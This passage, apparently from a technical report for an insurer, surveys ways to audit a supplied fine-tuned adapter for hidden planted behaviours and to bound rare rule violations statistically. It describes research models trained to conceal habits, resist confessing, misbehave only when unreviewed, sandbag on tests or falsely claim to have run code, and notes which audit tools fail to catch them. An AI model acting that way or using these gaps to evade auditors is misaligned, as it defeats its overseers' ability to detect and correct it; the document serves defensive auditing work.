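Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, and found that tools with informative output often failed to improve the investigation. Sometimes the investigator didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered with a vector built from an honest and a deceptive reply often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. When it read the Petri summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without them, and in half of the runs with summaries it used its questions to test ideas taken from them.

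Turning evidence into the right hypothesis was also hard. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found directions related to the input format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

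The tools worked best when they gave the investigator something specific to ask about. When the model that praised Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The insurer could likewise have its model write customers' letters. If an unusual number mention water damage, the insurer should test how the model handles those claims.

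### Why training on documents leaves more to find

Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on demonstration-trained models with the stronger training. When they used raw text continuation, they found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models with either level of training against confession.

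The likely reason is that document training teaches the model sentences that name the behaviour. Training against confession changes how the model replies in a chat, but an opening that looks like the start of a report can still lead it to write one of those sentences. A model trained on demonstrations learns the behaviour from examples, without any text that describes it.

A supplier's adapter was most likely trained on example letters, so it belongs in the harder group. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The insurer should therefore not expect the 58.0% success rate to apply to this adapter.

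### Subtracting the original model

Comparing the model's activations with and without the adapter doesn't depend on guessing the right question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and tuned versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions j, they calculated:

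δⱼ = average(h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

The original and fine-tuned models process the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's largely cancels out the text's content. The average difference shows what the tuning added, and it is a steering vector built from two models instead of two sets of examples.

The team interpreted the vector in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens, and recorded which tokens became likely. They also amplified it by adding it at every token while the tuned model answered ordinary requests, as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent. With the vector amplified, a model tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

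The tests covered 33 tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely tokens were relevant to the training. An investigator based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. The standard for identifying the aim was low, since naming the subject, such as cake baking, was often enough. The investigator with the activation differences gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the one without them.

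### Whether artificial models make this look easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of general web text improved in two.

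Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. One unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably, and when there were equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5. In the smallest Llama model, however, the mixture also weakened the false facts the training was meant to teach. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The researchers conclude that narrowly trained test models are poor stand-ins for broadly trained models, and that results on them overstate what an auditor could find.

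A supplied adapter may be closer to the artificial models than to a general chat model, because its training is narrow. The trace would then be strong, but it would probably consist of words about insurance, the subject of every example. Those words could obscure a habit present in one letter out of 50. The insurer could instead try subtracting the activations of a clean adapter trained on its own letters, which should cancel some of the trace left by the shared subject.

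More elaborate comparisons have not clearly improved on simple subtraction. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train a shared dictionary of directions on both models and give extra weight to directions that changed. On ten narrowly tuned models, their method beat methods based on sparse autoencoders and matched methods that don't use them.

### Comparing logits or text

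*Diff Mining* applies the same idea to logits. It subtracts the original model's logits from the tuned model's at each position in a set of web texts, lists the tokens whose logits rose most, and counts how often each token is listed. A token can be listed even if the model would almost never write it. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every ratio of unrelated texts to training texts tested, up to two to one. On a model with 52 planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of them.

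A further calculation groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code, it produced a separate group for each subject. Such grouping might help to separate a repair firm's name from ordinary insurance vocabulary. A developer can also amplify the logit difference during generation, using the expert and anti-expert formula with the tuned model as the expert and the original as the anti-expert. This makes rare behaviours more frequent, but amplifying too much makes the text incoherent.

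If only text is available, the insurer can still compare replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent both versions of a model 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a judge tested each group's summary on 500 new prompts. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, one summary said that the tuned version gave harmful advice. The judge found this difference on only 3.4% of the new prompts, but in each of those cases the tuned version was the one giving the harmful advice.

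The same procedure missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman, because none of its replies to those prompts expressed it. Similarly, the insurer's sample would have to include prompts about water damage. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also tests each proposed difference blind, on prompts that weren't used to propose it, to guard against false leads.

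### Asking a second model about the activations

An auditor has to interpret a list of tokens, and an activation oracle is a model trained to do some of that interpretation. The auditor gives the oracle a question in plain English and activations from the model under test, and the oracle writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, classifying a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations.

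The oracle receives each activation v through a placeholder token, whose own activation h becomes:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars denote length, so the added vector is always as long as the one already there. The oracle can therefore accept vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between a tuned model and its original. Without any adjustment for the task, it used such differences to identify the subject of harmful training about as well as Minder and colleagues' method. On models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

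Training takes about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracle must match the original model but needs no retraining for each new adapter. Its main weakness is that it answers even when it has little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that answers are often vague, and that an oracle may only be using the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text, which the auditor could have read anyway.

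Their improved training made answers more specific and reduced invented details, though these remained common. Repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree helps more. On one secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but this excluded four out of five cases. An insurer should treat a single answer as a suggestion and give more weight to one that recurs when the question is repeated.

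### Training a model to report what it has learned

Another approach adds a second adapter that makes the tuned model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 682 tuned models with known behaviours in eight categories. They trained one reporting adapter across six of the categories, so that each model described its behaviour when asked a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. They then attached the same adapter to models it had not been trained on.

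With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing raw text, so the lead may be only one percentage point. The adapter did better on an attack that earlier tools might miss, in which nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. It revealed the loss of refusals at least once in seven of the nine, but never the cipher.

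The adapter works only on models fine-tuned from the same original model, and it produces many false positives. For two models that deliberately did badly on tests, 33.0% of its answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for models without it.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new reporting adapter for each model they audit. They need its weights and the data used to tune it, and they proceed as follows:

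1. Run the tuned model on up to 500 of its training prompts and as many neutral ones, and subtract the average activations to get a behaviour direction v.
2. Have the model answer general questions about itself, and train a reporting adapter that keeps its activations close to v while it answers.
3. Penalise activations typical of performing a behaviour instead of describing it, so that a model trained to switch to French says so in English.

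The training objective has a term for each purpose:

L = L_text + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

L_text keeps the answers fluent, and L_S is the penalty in the third step. L_A averages max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)) over several layers. An activation h with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to v gets a penalty of 0.15, and the penalty is zero once the similarity reaches 0.2. Removing any of the three terms ruined the reports.

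The tests covered eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. With the new method, an average of 66% of questions produced at least one correct report in five tries, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. That adapter scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases and 0% on one that switched to French entirely. The new method also reduced invented behaviours from 59% of all answers to 29%, according to the judge model. Labels from six independent raters suggest a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

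Since the method requires the training data, it is useful only if it reveals more than reading the data would. Some evidence suggests that it does. A model trained to give false answers to trivia questions reported a general tendency to say untrue things. However, the raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classed at this level of generality. The method also relies on the supplier to hand over all the training data, because the direction v comes from that data. If the letters about water damage are missing, v probably won't include the habit the model learned from them.

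### Training part of the model on a suspicion

Limited-parameter fine-tuning can test a model for a suspected behaviour even when the trigger is unknown. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a random 3–25% of the trainable parameters change. If the model already has the behaviour in some narrow context, this training should spread it to ordinary prompts. Otherwise, the model has to learn the behaviour from scratch, which takes more parameters or more steps.

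The measure is the share of full training's effect that partial training achieves:

R = score with some parameters trained / score with all parameters trained

If the supplied model scores 60 for recommending the repair firm after partial training and 80 after full training, R is 0.75. If a clean model scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.1, and the gap suggests that the supplied model had already partly learned the behavior. The comparison only works if the fraction of parameters trained is too small to teach the clean model the behavior but large enough to bring it out in the supplied model.

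Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its system prompt said nobody would review its replies. Ten prompt-based attacks could not distinguish the two models in each pair, but training 5% of the parameters could. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. All seven had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, the combination that defeated most tools in the main benchmark. But this comparison favours the new method, because Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly and trained them on examples of a related behaviour.

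Behaviours that nobody planted are better evidence. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, and an earlier team needed a large search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

Auditors must already have a behaviour in mind to test for, and the method doesn't show what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The choice of control is a particular problem for the insurer, because an adapter trained on insurance letters may learn any new habit in such letters faster than the original model would. A fairer control is a clean adapter trained on similar letters, together with a set of examples recommending a firm unconnected to the supplier.

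### An order of work for the supplied adapter

The insurer should start with the checks that need the least access, because their results can guide the later ones.

| Step | What the insurer does | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets the training data and the exact original model, and reads a sample of the data | The supplier's cooperation |
| 2 | Compares replies with and without the adapter, on past claims and unrelated prompts | Text from both versions |
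| 3 | Lists the tokens that the adapter makes more likely in unrelated text | Logits from both versions |
| 4 | Reads and amplifies the activation differences, and puts them to an oracle if one exists | Activations from both versions |
| 5 | Runs an investigator that has the model continue raw text, write customers' letters and complete forced openings | Control over the exact input, without the chat format |
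| 6 | Trains the model to report its behaviour, or attaches a published reporting adapter for the same original | Weights, and for new training the tuning data |
| 7 | Trains a small share of the parameters on each remaining suspicion | Trainable weights, examples and a clean control |

If a repair firm's name is among the raised tokens, the investigator should ask about repairs, and the last step should use examples that recommend the firm. The insurer should then look for an ordinary claim that produces the recommendation with the adapter but not without it, regardless of what suggested the idea. A model's report about itself is not enough, because such reports are often wrong.

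The insurer can measure how much this process misses by training a similar habit into its own adapter, using demonstrations and plenty of ordinary letters, and then giving the adapter to auditors who don't know what the habit is. Including a few clean adapters would show how often the auditors raise false alarms.

If the supplier offers the tuned model only through an interface, most of these steps are impossible. The insurer can still compare replies and chat with the model, which found the planted behaviour in about a third of AuditBench runs. The insurer can reasonably make the adapter file and its training data a condition of the purchase. With the data, it can also remove the letters it doesn't trust and train its own adapter on the rest.

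## Bounding the probability that a response breaks a rule

Searches and audits can find a response that promises payment, but they can't show that such responses stay within the insurer's limit of one in 10,000. For that, the insurer needs a certificate, which states how often the assistant can break the rule and under what assumptions.

### Counting violations in a sample

The simplest certificate comes from running the assistant many times and counting the violations. The usual way to turn the count into a range is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If x of n independent responses break the rule, the 95% interval runs from p_low to p_high, where:

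P(x or more violations, if the true rate is p_low) = 0.025

P(x or fewer violations, if the true rate is p_high) = 0.025

If no response breaks the rule, p_low is 0 and the upper limit is:

p_high = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If none of 3,000 responses breaks the rule, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.12%. If the true rate were that high, a sample of 3,000 responses would contain no violations only 2.5% of the time. With one violation in the sample, the interval would run from 0.0008% to 0.19%.

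The number of clean responses needed is about 3.7 divided by the limit. A limit of one in a million takes 3.7 million responses, or 37 years of the insurer's claims. A limit of one in 10,000 takes about 36,900, which is feasible even if a person has to read a few hundred false alarms. One confirmed promise among them would raise the upper limit to 1.5 in 10,000. The insurer should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

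If the insurer sends one claim 3,000 times, the interval bounds the probability that a reply to that claim breaks the rule. To bound the average probability over all claims, the insurer can instead send 3,000 randomly chosen claims once each. Both approaches need only the text of the replies, so they work with closed models.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out two drawbacks of the confidence interval. When violations are very rare, the sample usually contains none, so the lower limit is zero. The interval can also miss the true rate, which happens up to 5% of the time at 95% confidence.

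### Exploring the tree of possible replies

With an open model, anyone can use the next-token distributions to calculate the exact probability of any given reply, which allows bounds that hold with certainty. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these exact probabilities to bound how likely a reply to one prompt is to follow a rule.

Their program treats the possible replies as a tree that starts from an empty reply and branches at every token. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished text and runs the model once to find out what could come next. When a text reaches the end marker, a checker decides whether it breaks the rule. Suppose a customer asks when the money will arrive, and the assistant answers in two words:

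| Text the model continues | What could follow | Compliant | Violating | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | "Under" 50%, "Documents" 30%, "Payment" 10%, others 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "Under" | "Under review" 45%, others 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "Under review" | end of reply 42%, others 3% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| "Documents" | "Documents needed" 29%, others 1% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| "Documents needed" | end of reply 28%, others 1% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
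| "Payment" | "Payment Friday" 6%, others 4% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| "Payment Friday" | end of reply 5%, others 1% | 70% | 5% | 25% |

After seven runs of the model, 70% of the probability lies on replies that the checker has confirmed as compliant and 5% on a confirmed promise. The other 25% could belong to either group. The probability of a compliant reply is therefore between 70% and 95%, and the probability of a promise is between 5% and 30%. The lower and upper bounds are correct after every step, so the auditor can stop at any time.

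Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that expanding the most probable text first requires the fewest expansions. To resolve every text with a probability above some tolerance, any such program has to expand every unfinished text above that tolerance. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so this order reaches all of those unfinished texts before any others.

The paper's 2026 revision reports tests on five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The rules banned revealing email addresses from the leaked Enron correspondence, writing insecure code, and writing toxic text. Each rule was tested with 300 prompts, each combining a request with a system prompt designed to provoke violations. A prompt counted as risky if the probability that the model's reply would break the rule was more than 10%.

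For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues' method certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. For email addresses, the two methods found almost the same number, but sampling took 13 times as many runs.

The figure of 7.6 is weak evidence about ordinary sampling, because the sampling method also had to produce bounds that were certain. It added up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it drew, so repeated replies contributed nothing. A Clopper–Pearson interval would have done much better. On the toxicity prompts, an average of at least 68% of Gemma 3 12B's probability lay on violating replies. The budget of 2,500 model runs per prompt is enough to sample 78 replies of 32 tokens. If 53 of those (68%) were toxic, the 95% interval would start above 50%, far above the 10%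 threshold. Sampling would also have found most of these risky prompts, though without the certainty that the tree search offers.

Certifying that violations are rare is much harder. To certify the insurer's limit of one in 10,000, the unresolved share would have to fall below 0.01%. On the toxicity task with Qwen3-4B, raising the average number of model runs per prompt from 82 to 4,068 reduced that share only from 26.8% to 17.8%. The program also saves memory by setting aside the least probable tokens and counting them as unresolved. On the toxicity task, this step left an average of 1.8% of the probability unresolved.

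Varied wording makes the problem worse. In another test, a reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 of its lines of reasoning. The program could certify the answer as safe for only one of those 301, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a tiny probability. The insurer's explanations are much longer than the 32 tokens allowed in these tests, so this method can't certify them at the required rate.

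It suits the `decision` field better, because the format mask allows only four values there. An insurer with an open model can calculate the exact probability of each in a few runs. But those probabilities hold only for the reasoning that came before the decision. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of ten coding prompts were risky after some lines of reasoning and safe after others. The insurer would therefore have to sample many lines of reasoning for each claim.

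### Searching for violations with an activation direction

If violations are very rare, the most probable branches contain almost none of them. Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree but use the model's activations to choose which branches to explore. They compute a harmful direction as the difference between the mean activations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. The search favours partial replies that are fairly probable and whose activations are close to this direction. Whenever the checker flags a partial reply, the program adds that reply's probability to a running total.

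The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of a violation, however poor the direction is. The direction affects only which branches the program explores. The probabilities come from the model without any steering, and the program counts each reply only once. If the search finds two violating replies with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001, the true probability of a violation is at least 0.00003. With a bad direction, the search would find fewer violating replies and give a lower total.

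For the same reason, the search can never show that a model is safe. If it finds no violations, the lower bound is zero, which holds for every model. Certifying safety requires an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and that bound must account for the branches the search skipped.

Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling found no violation and gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for the probability of one. The guided search gave a proven lower bound of four in ten million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the highest lower bound was three in 100 trillion, which proves that a violation is possible, though a company would almost certainly never see one at that rate.

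Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two tree searches on 200 combinations of model and prompt, giving each search about the same budget. Their search certified 92 combinations as risky, and the guided search certified 51. They used their own version of the guided search and a threshold of 10%, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed the guided search for much rarer violations.

The guided search stops at the first flagged text, so it also requires that later words can't undo a violation. A promise of payment doesn't quite meet this condition. "We will pay" may continue with "close attention to your photographs", and even a complete promise might be withdrawn in the next sentence.

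### Estimating rare violations

An estimate can be much closer to the true rate than these bounds, but it comes without their guarantee. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a copy of the model towards the violation so that it happens often, then correct for the steering by importance weighting. Each violating reply counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one:

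estimate = (1/n) × Σ p_original(y) / p_steered(y), summed over the violating replies y

Suppose one particular promise has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the steered copy. About 100 of 500 steered replies will contain it, and each counts as 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001.

Too much steering produces replies that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered distribution with the original one and may steer only the first few tokens. On harmful requests, their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

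Their results also show why one reply per prompt is a weak test. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

The average of many such estimates is correct, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the steered copy rarely produces one kind of violation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 replies for each of three categories of harm. The method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% compared with 10,000 direct samples.

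Their alternative generates every token with the original model. It keeps a fixed number of partial replies and, at intervals, groups them by how similar their activations are. It then copies or drops replies so that each group has the same number. Later in the reply, it groups them by the checker's score instead. Suppose there are eight partial replies, each with a weight of 1/8, and seven look ordinary while one looks as if it may lead to a promise. The method keeps four ordinary replies, which share a weight of 7/8, and makes four copies of the unusual one, which share a weight of 1/8. If one of those copies ends in a promise, it adds 1/32 to the estimate.

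Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor. In the same three categories, the errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. A single run is still unreliable. In a test with a tiny story-writing model, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000, and the spread between runs was larger than that probability. The reference figure came from 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, too few to show which of the better methods was most accurate.

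The alternative also works better when the definition of a violation changes. Liu and colleagues generated stories for a strict definition of toxicity and reused them for the broadest of three looser ones. Estimates from methods that targeted the strict definition were about 60% too low, while their own estimates were off by 1% to 14%. An insurer whose lawyers add "You should hear about your payment soon" to the banned phrases could rescore its old samples instead of generating new ones.

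### From one prompt to many

All the calculations with trees and steering concern a single prompt, and a small rewording can greatly change the probability. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, rephrasing raised the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply from 0.02% to 45%. A low rate for one customer's letter about a leaking roof is therefore little evidence that the rate will be low for the next customer's letter.

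A certificate for many prompts needs a precise description of the prompts it covers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such descriptions. The developer draws a graph of what can vary and writes a short program that picks a random combination and turns it into a prompt. The insurer's program might choose the type of damage, whether a receipt is missing, and how many times the customer has already written. Each draw is independent, so a Clopper–Pearson interval applies to the results.

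Chaudhary and colleagues used 200 random road scenes to test whether Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, could tell that a right turn was possible. The 95% interval for its accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. An average over both would have hidden the failure in heavy rain.

The insurer's average can hide a failure in the same way. If 1% of customers plead with the assistant to say yes and it promises payment to 10% of them, the overall rate is 0.1%, which is below the 0.12% upper limit from 3,000 clean responses. A separate sample of pleading letters would quickly reveal the problem.

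One can also combine the two kinds of certificate by drawing random prompts and using the tree search to bound the probability of a rule-breaking response to each. Chaudhary and colleagues did this with an earlier version of the search and found, with 95% confidence, at least a 24% chance that Qwen3-4B would reveal private email information under adversarial prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues did it for all their tasks. Of 300 toxicity prompts for Qwen3-4B, they certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe, and could not certify the other 104 either way. The interval for the share certified as risky was 13.8% to 22.8%. Only the lower end is a bound on the true share of risky prompts, because some of the uncertified prompts may be risky too.

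A company may also want to know how risky the worst prompt will be. If a share F of prompts has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. If 99% of prompts are below it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts is above it. Angell and colleagues predicted such chances well for their rephrased requests. But they split the rephrasings at random, so most requests appeared, in different words, in both the data used to make the predictions and the data used to test them. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

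### Bounding a judge's errors

Every rate so far is the share of replies that a checker flags. When the checker is a model, its error rate needs a bound too. The simple way to bound it is to label a few hundred examples that the checker has never seen and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid setting labelled examples aside. They train a judge with a very small adapter, compress the adapter, and count the bits needed to describe it. An adapter that takes few bits cannot have memorised many examples, so its error on the training data must be close to its error on new data. For a training error e, a true error R and n examples, their bound is equivalent to:

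e ln(e/R) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − R)) ≤ (C + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05)) / n

C is roughly 0.7 times the number of bits, plus a small term for recording the length. The certified error is the largest R that satisfies the inequality, and the bound holds with 95% confidence. For an 80-bit adapter with a training error of 10%, the certified error is 27% with 792 examples and 10.7% with 300,567.

Lamb and colleagues tested five safety judges of up to 8 billion parameters. On the largest dataset, the certified bounds on their error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Ordinary LoRA adapters took up at least 800,000 bits and gave no useful bound, although their error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower.

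A low overall error rate would not be enough for the insurer, because if one response in 10,000 contains a promise, a judge that never flags anything is wrong only 0.01% of the time. The insurer should test the judge on confirmed promises to measure how many it misses. If the judge catches all 200 promises in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1.8%. The upper limit on the rate of promises, calculated from 3,000 clean responses, then rises only from 0.123% to 0.125%, provided that the 200 test promises resemble those the assistant would write.

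### Conditions attached to a certificate

Constrained decoding gives a stronger guarantee than any of these methods, but for a narrower kind of rule.

| Method | Result | Covers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with Clopper–Pearson | An interval that holds with a chosen confidence | One prompt, or the prompts sampled from | Text |
| Tree search, most probable first | Two certain bounds | One prompt | Next-token distributions |
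| Tree search guided by activations | A certain lower bound on violations | One prompt | Activations |
| Steering and reweighting | An estimate | One prompt | Activations |
| Constrained decoding | No completed record breaks the format | Every prompt | Logits, or the provider's enforcement |

The mask works the same way whatever the customer writes, so it needs no sample of claims. But it does not guarantee that the record is true.

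The other certificates depend on the checker, the prompts, the decoding settings and the length of the reply. The checker determines what the result means, so a certificate about toxic text is about text that scored above a threshold on one classifier. The prompts matter because a sample from last year's claims may not represent the claims that follow a flood.

Decoding settings change the probabilities. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to the same prompt, they found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1. The tree search was tested only at a temperature of 1 without a format mask. The insurer should collect its sample with the same prompt, reasoning settings and format enforcement that it will use for customers' claims. If it discards flagged replies and generates new ones, the sample should contain only the replies it would send. A person or a second checker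 then has to look for promises in them, because the first checker has already passed them all.

Length limits can also hide violations. In the toxicity and code tests, the tree search treated a reply as complete after 32 tokens, so anything the model would have written later did not count. A promise often comes in the last sentence of a letter, so the insurer's sample should contain whole explanations, up to the longest the deployed assistant can write.

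## Checking that the deployed system is the one that was tested

A certificate applies only to the system that produced the sample. If the insurer later changes the base model, the prompt or any other part, the probability of every reply can change. Even a shift too small for readers to notice could raise the rate of promises far above the insurer's limit.

Changes that look minor, such as renaming a schema field, can have large effects. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with copies that had their weights compressed to 8-bit numbers. Llama 3 8B's score on a maths test fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the 70-billion-parameter version's score stayed at 35.6%. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests after every known change, and it needs a precise record of the system to recognise when something has changed.

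### A record of the tested configuration

| Part | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and a hash of the weight files |
| Adapter | Hash, strength, and whether the insurer merged it into the model |
| Steering vector | Hash, layer, strength and the tokens on which it acts |
| Prompt | Full text, tokenizer, and the template that marks the system's and user's turns |
| Grammar | The schema, and the name and version of the engine |
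| Sampling | Temperature, cut-offs, random seeds, reasoning setting, length limit and number of retries |
| Numerical precision | Number formats, serving software and type of graphics processor |
| Tests | Claims, judge and checker with their prompts, every reply and score, and the dates |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different code. A hash of the original weights does not identify a compressed copy, because the compressed file also depends on how the weights were compressed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends that whoever compresses a model sign a list of the inputs, so that others can rebuild the file and check that it matches. For one common file format, the list must include a compiler setting, the recipe for each block of weights, and a hash of the data that guided the compression.

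A second party who rebuilds the system from this record should still not expect identical letters. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the processor is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different replies. The second party should therefore compare rates, such as the share of correct decisions, and rescore the stored replies to check the judge.

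### Model equality testing

If the insurer uses the model through another company's interface, it can record its own settings but not the weights or the serving software. The provider may change these without notice or make a mistake in running them. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

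Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference, P, and from the service, Q, and asks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. The statistic is:

D = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

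Each average covers pairs of replies to the same prompt. Suppose the reference replies are "Under review today" and "Under review now", and the service's replies are "Needs more documents" and "Needs your documents". If each word is one token, the similarity is 2 for two replies from the same source and 0 for two from different sources, so D is 4. If P and Q are the same distribution, D averages zero. To judge whether a value of D is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often D is at least as large.

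Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with ten replies each, cut off at 50 tokens. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median detection rate for compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning on unrelated data. After Llama 3 8B had trained on code for only 42 steps, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

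"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 public services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11 whose outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A difference in outputs doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. Across services, the size of the difference explained about 39% of the variation in how far their coding scores diverged.

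A customer of a closed model has no reference weights, so according to *From Models to Services* (2026), it can detect drift only by comparing the service's current replies with its earlier ones. The insurer could save ten replies to each of 25 past claims on the day of its main tests, then resend those claims every week. At a 5% threshold, the insurer should expect two or three false alarms a year. A real alarm would be a reason to rerun the tests of decisions, tone and promises.

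### Substituted models

A provider may send some requests to a cheaper model to save money, and Cai and colleagues found that this is hard to detect from text alone. When 20% of replies came from an 8-bit copy of the advertised model, the equality test did no better than chance. Asking the model its name didn't help, because the compressed copy gives the same answer as the original. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

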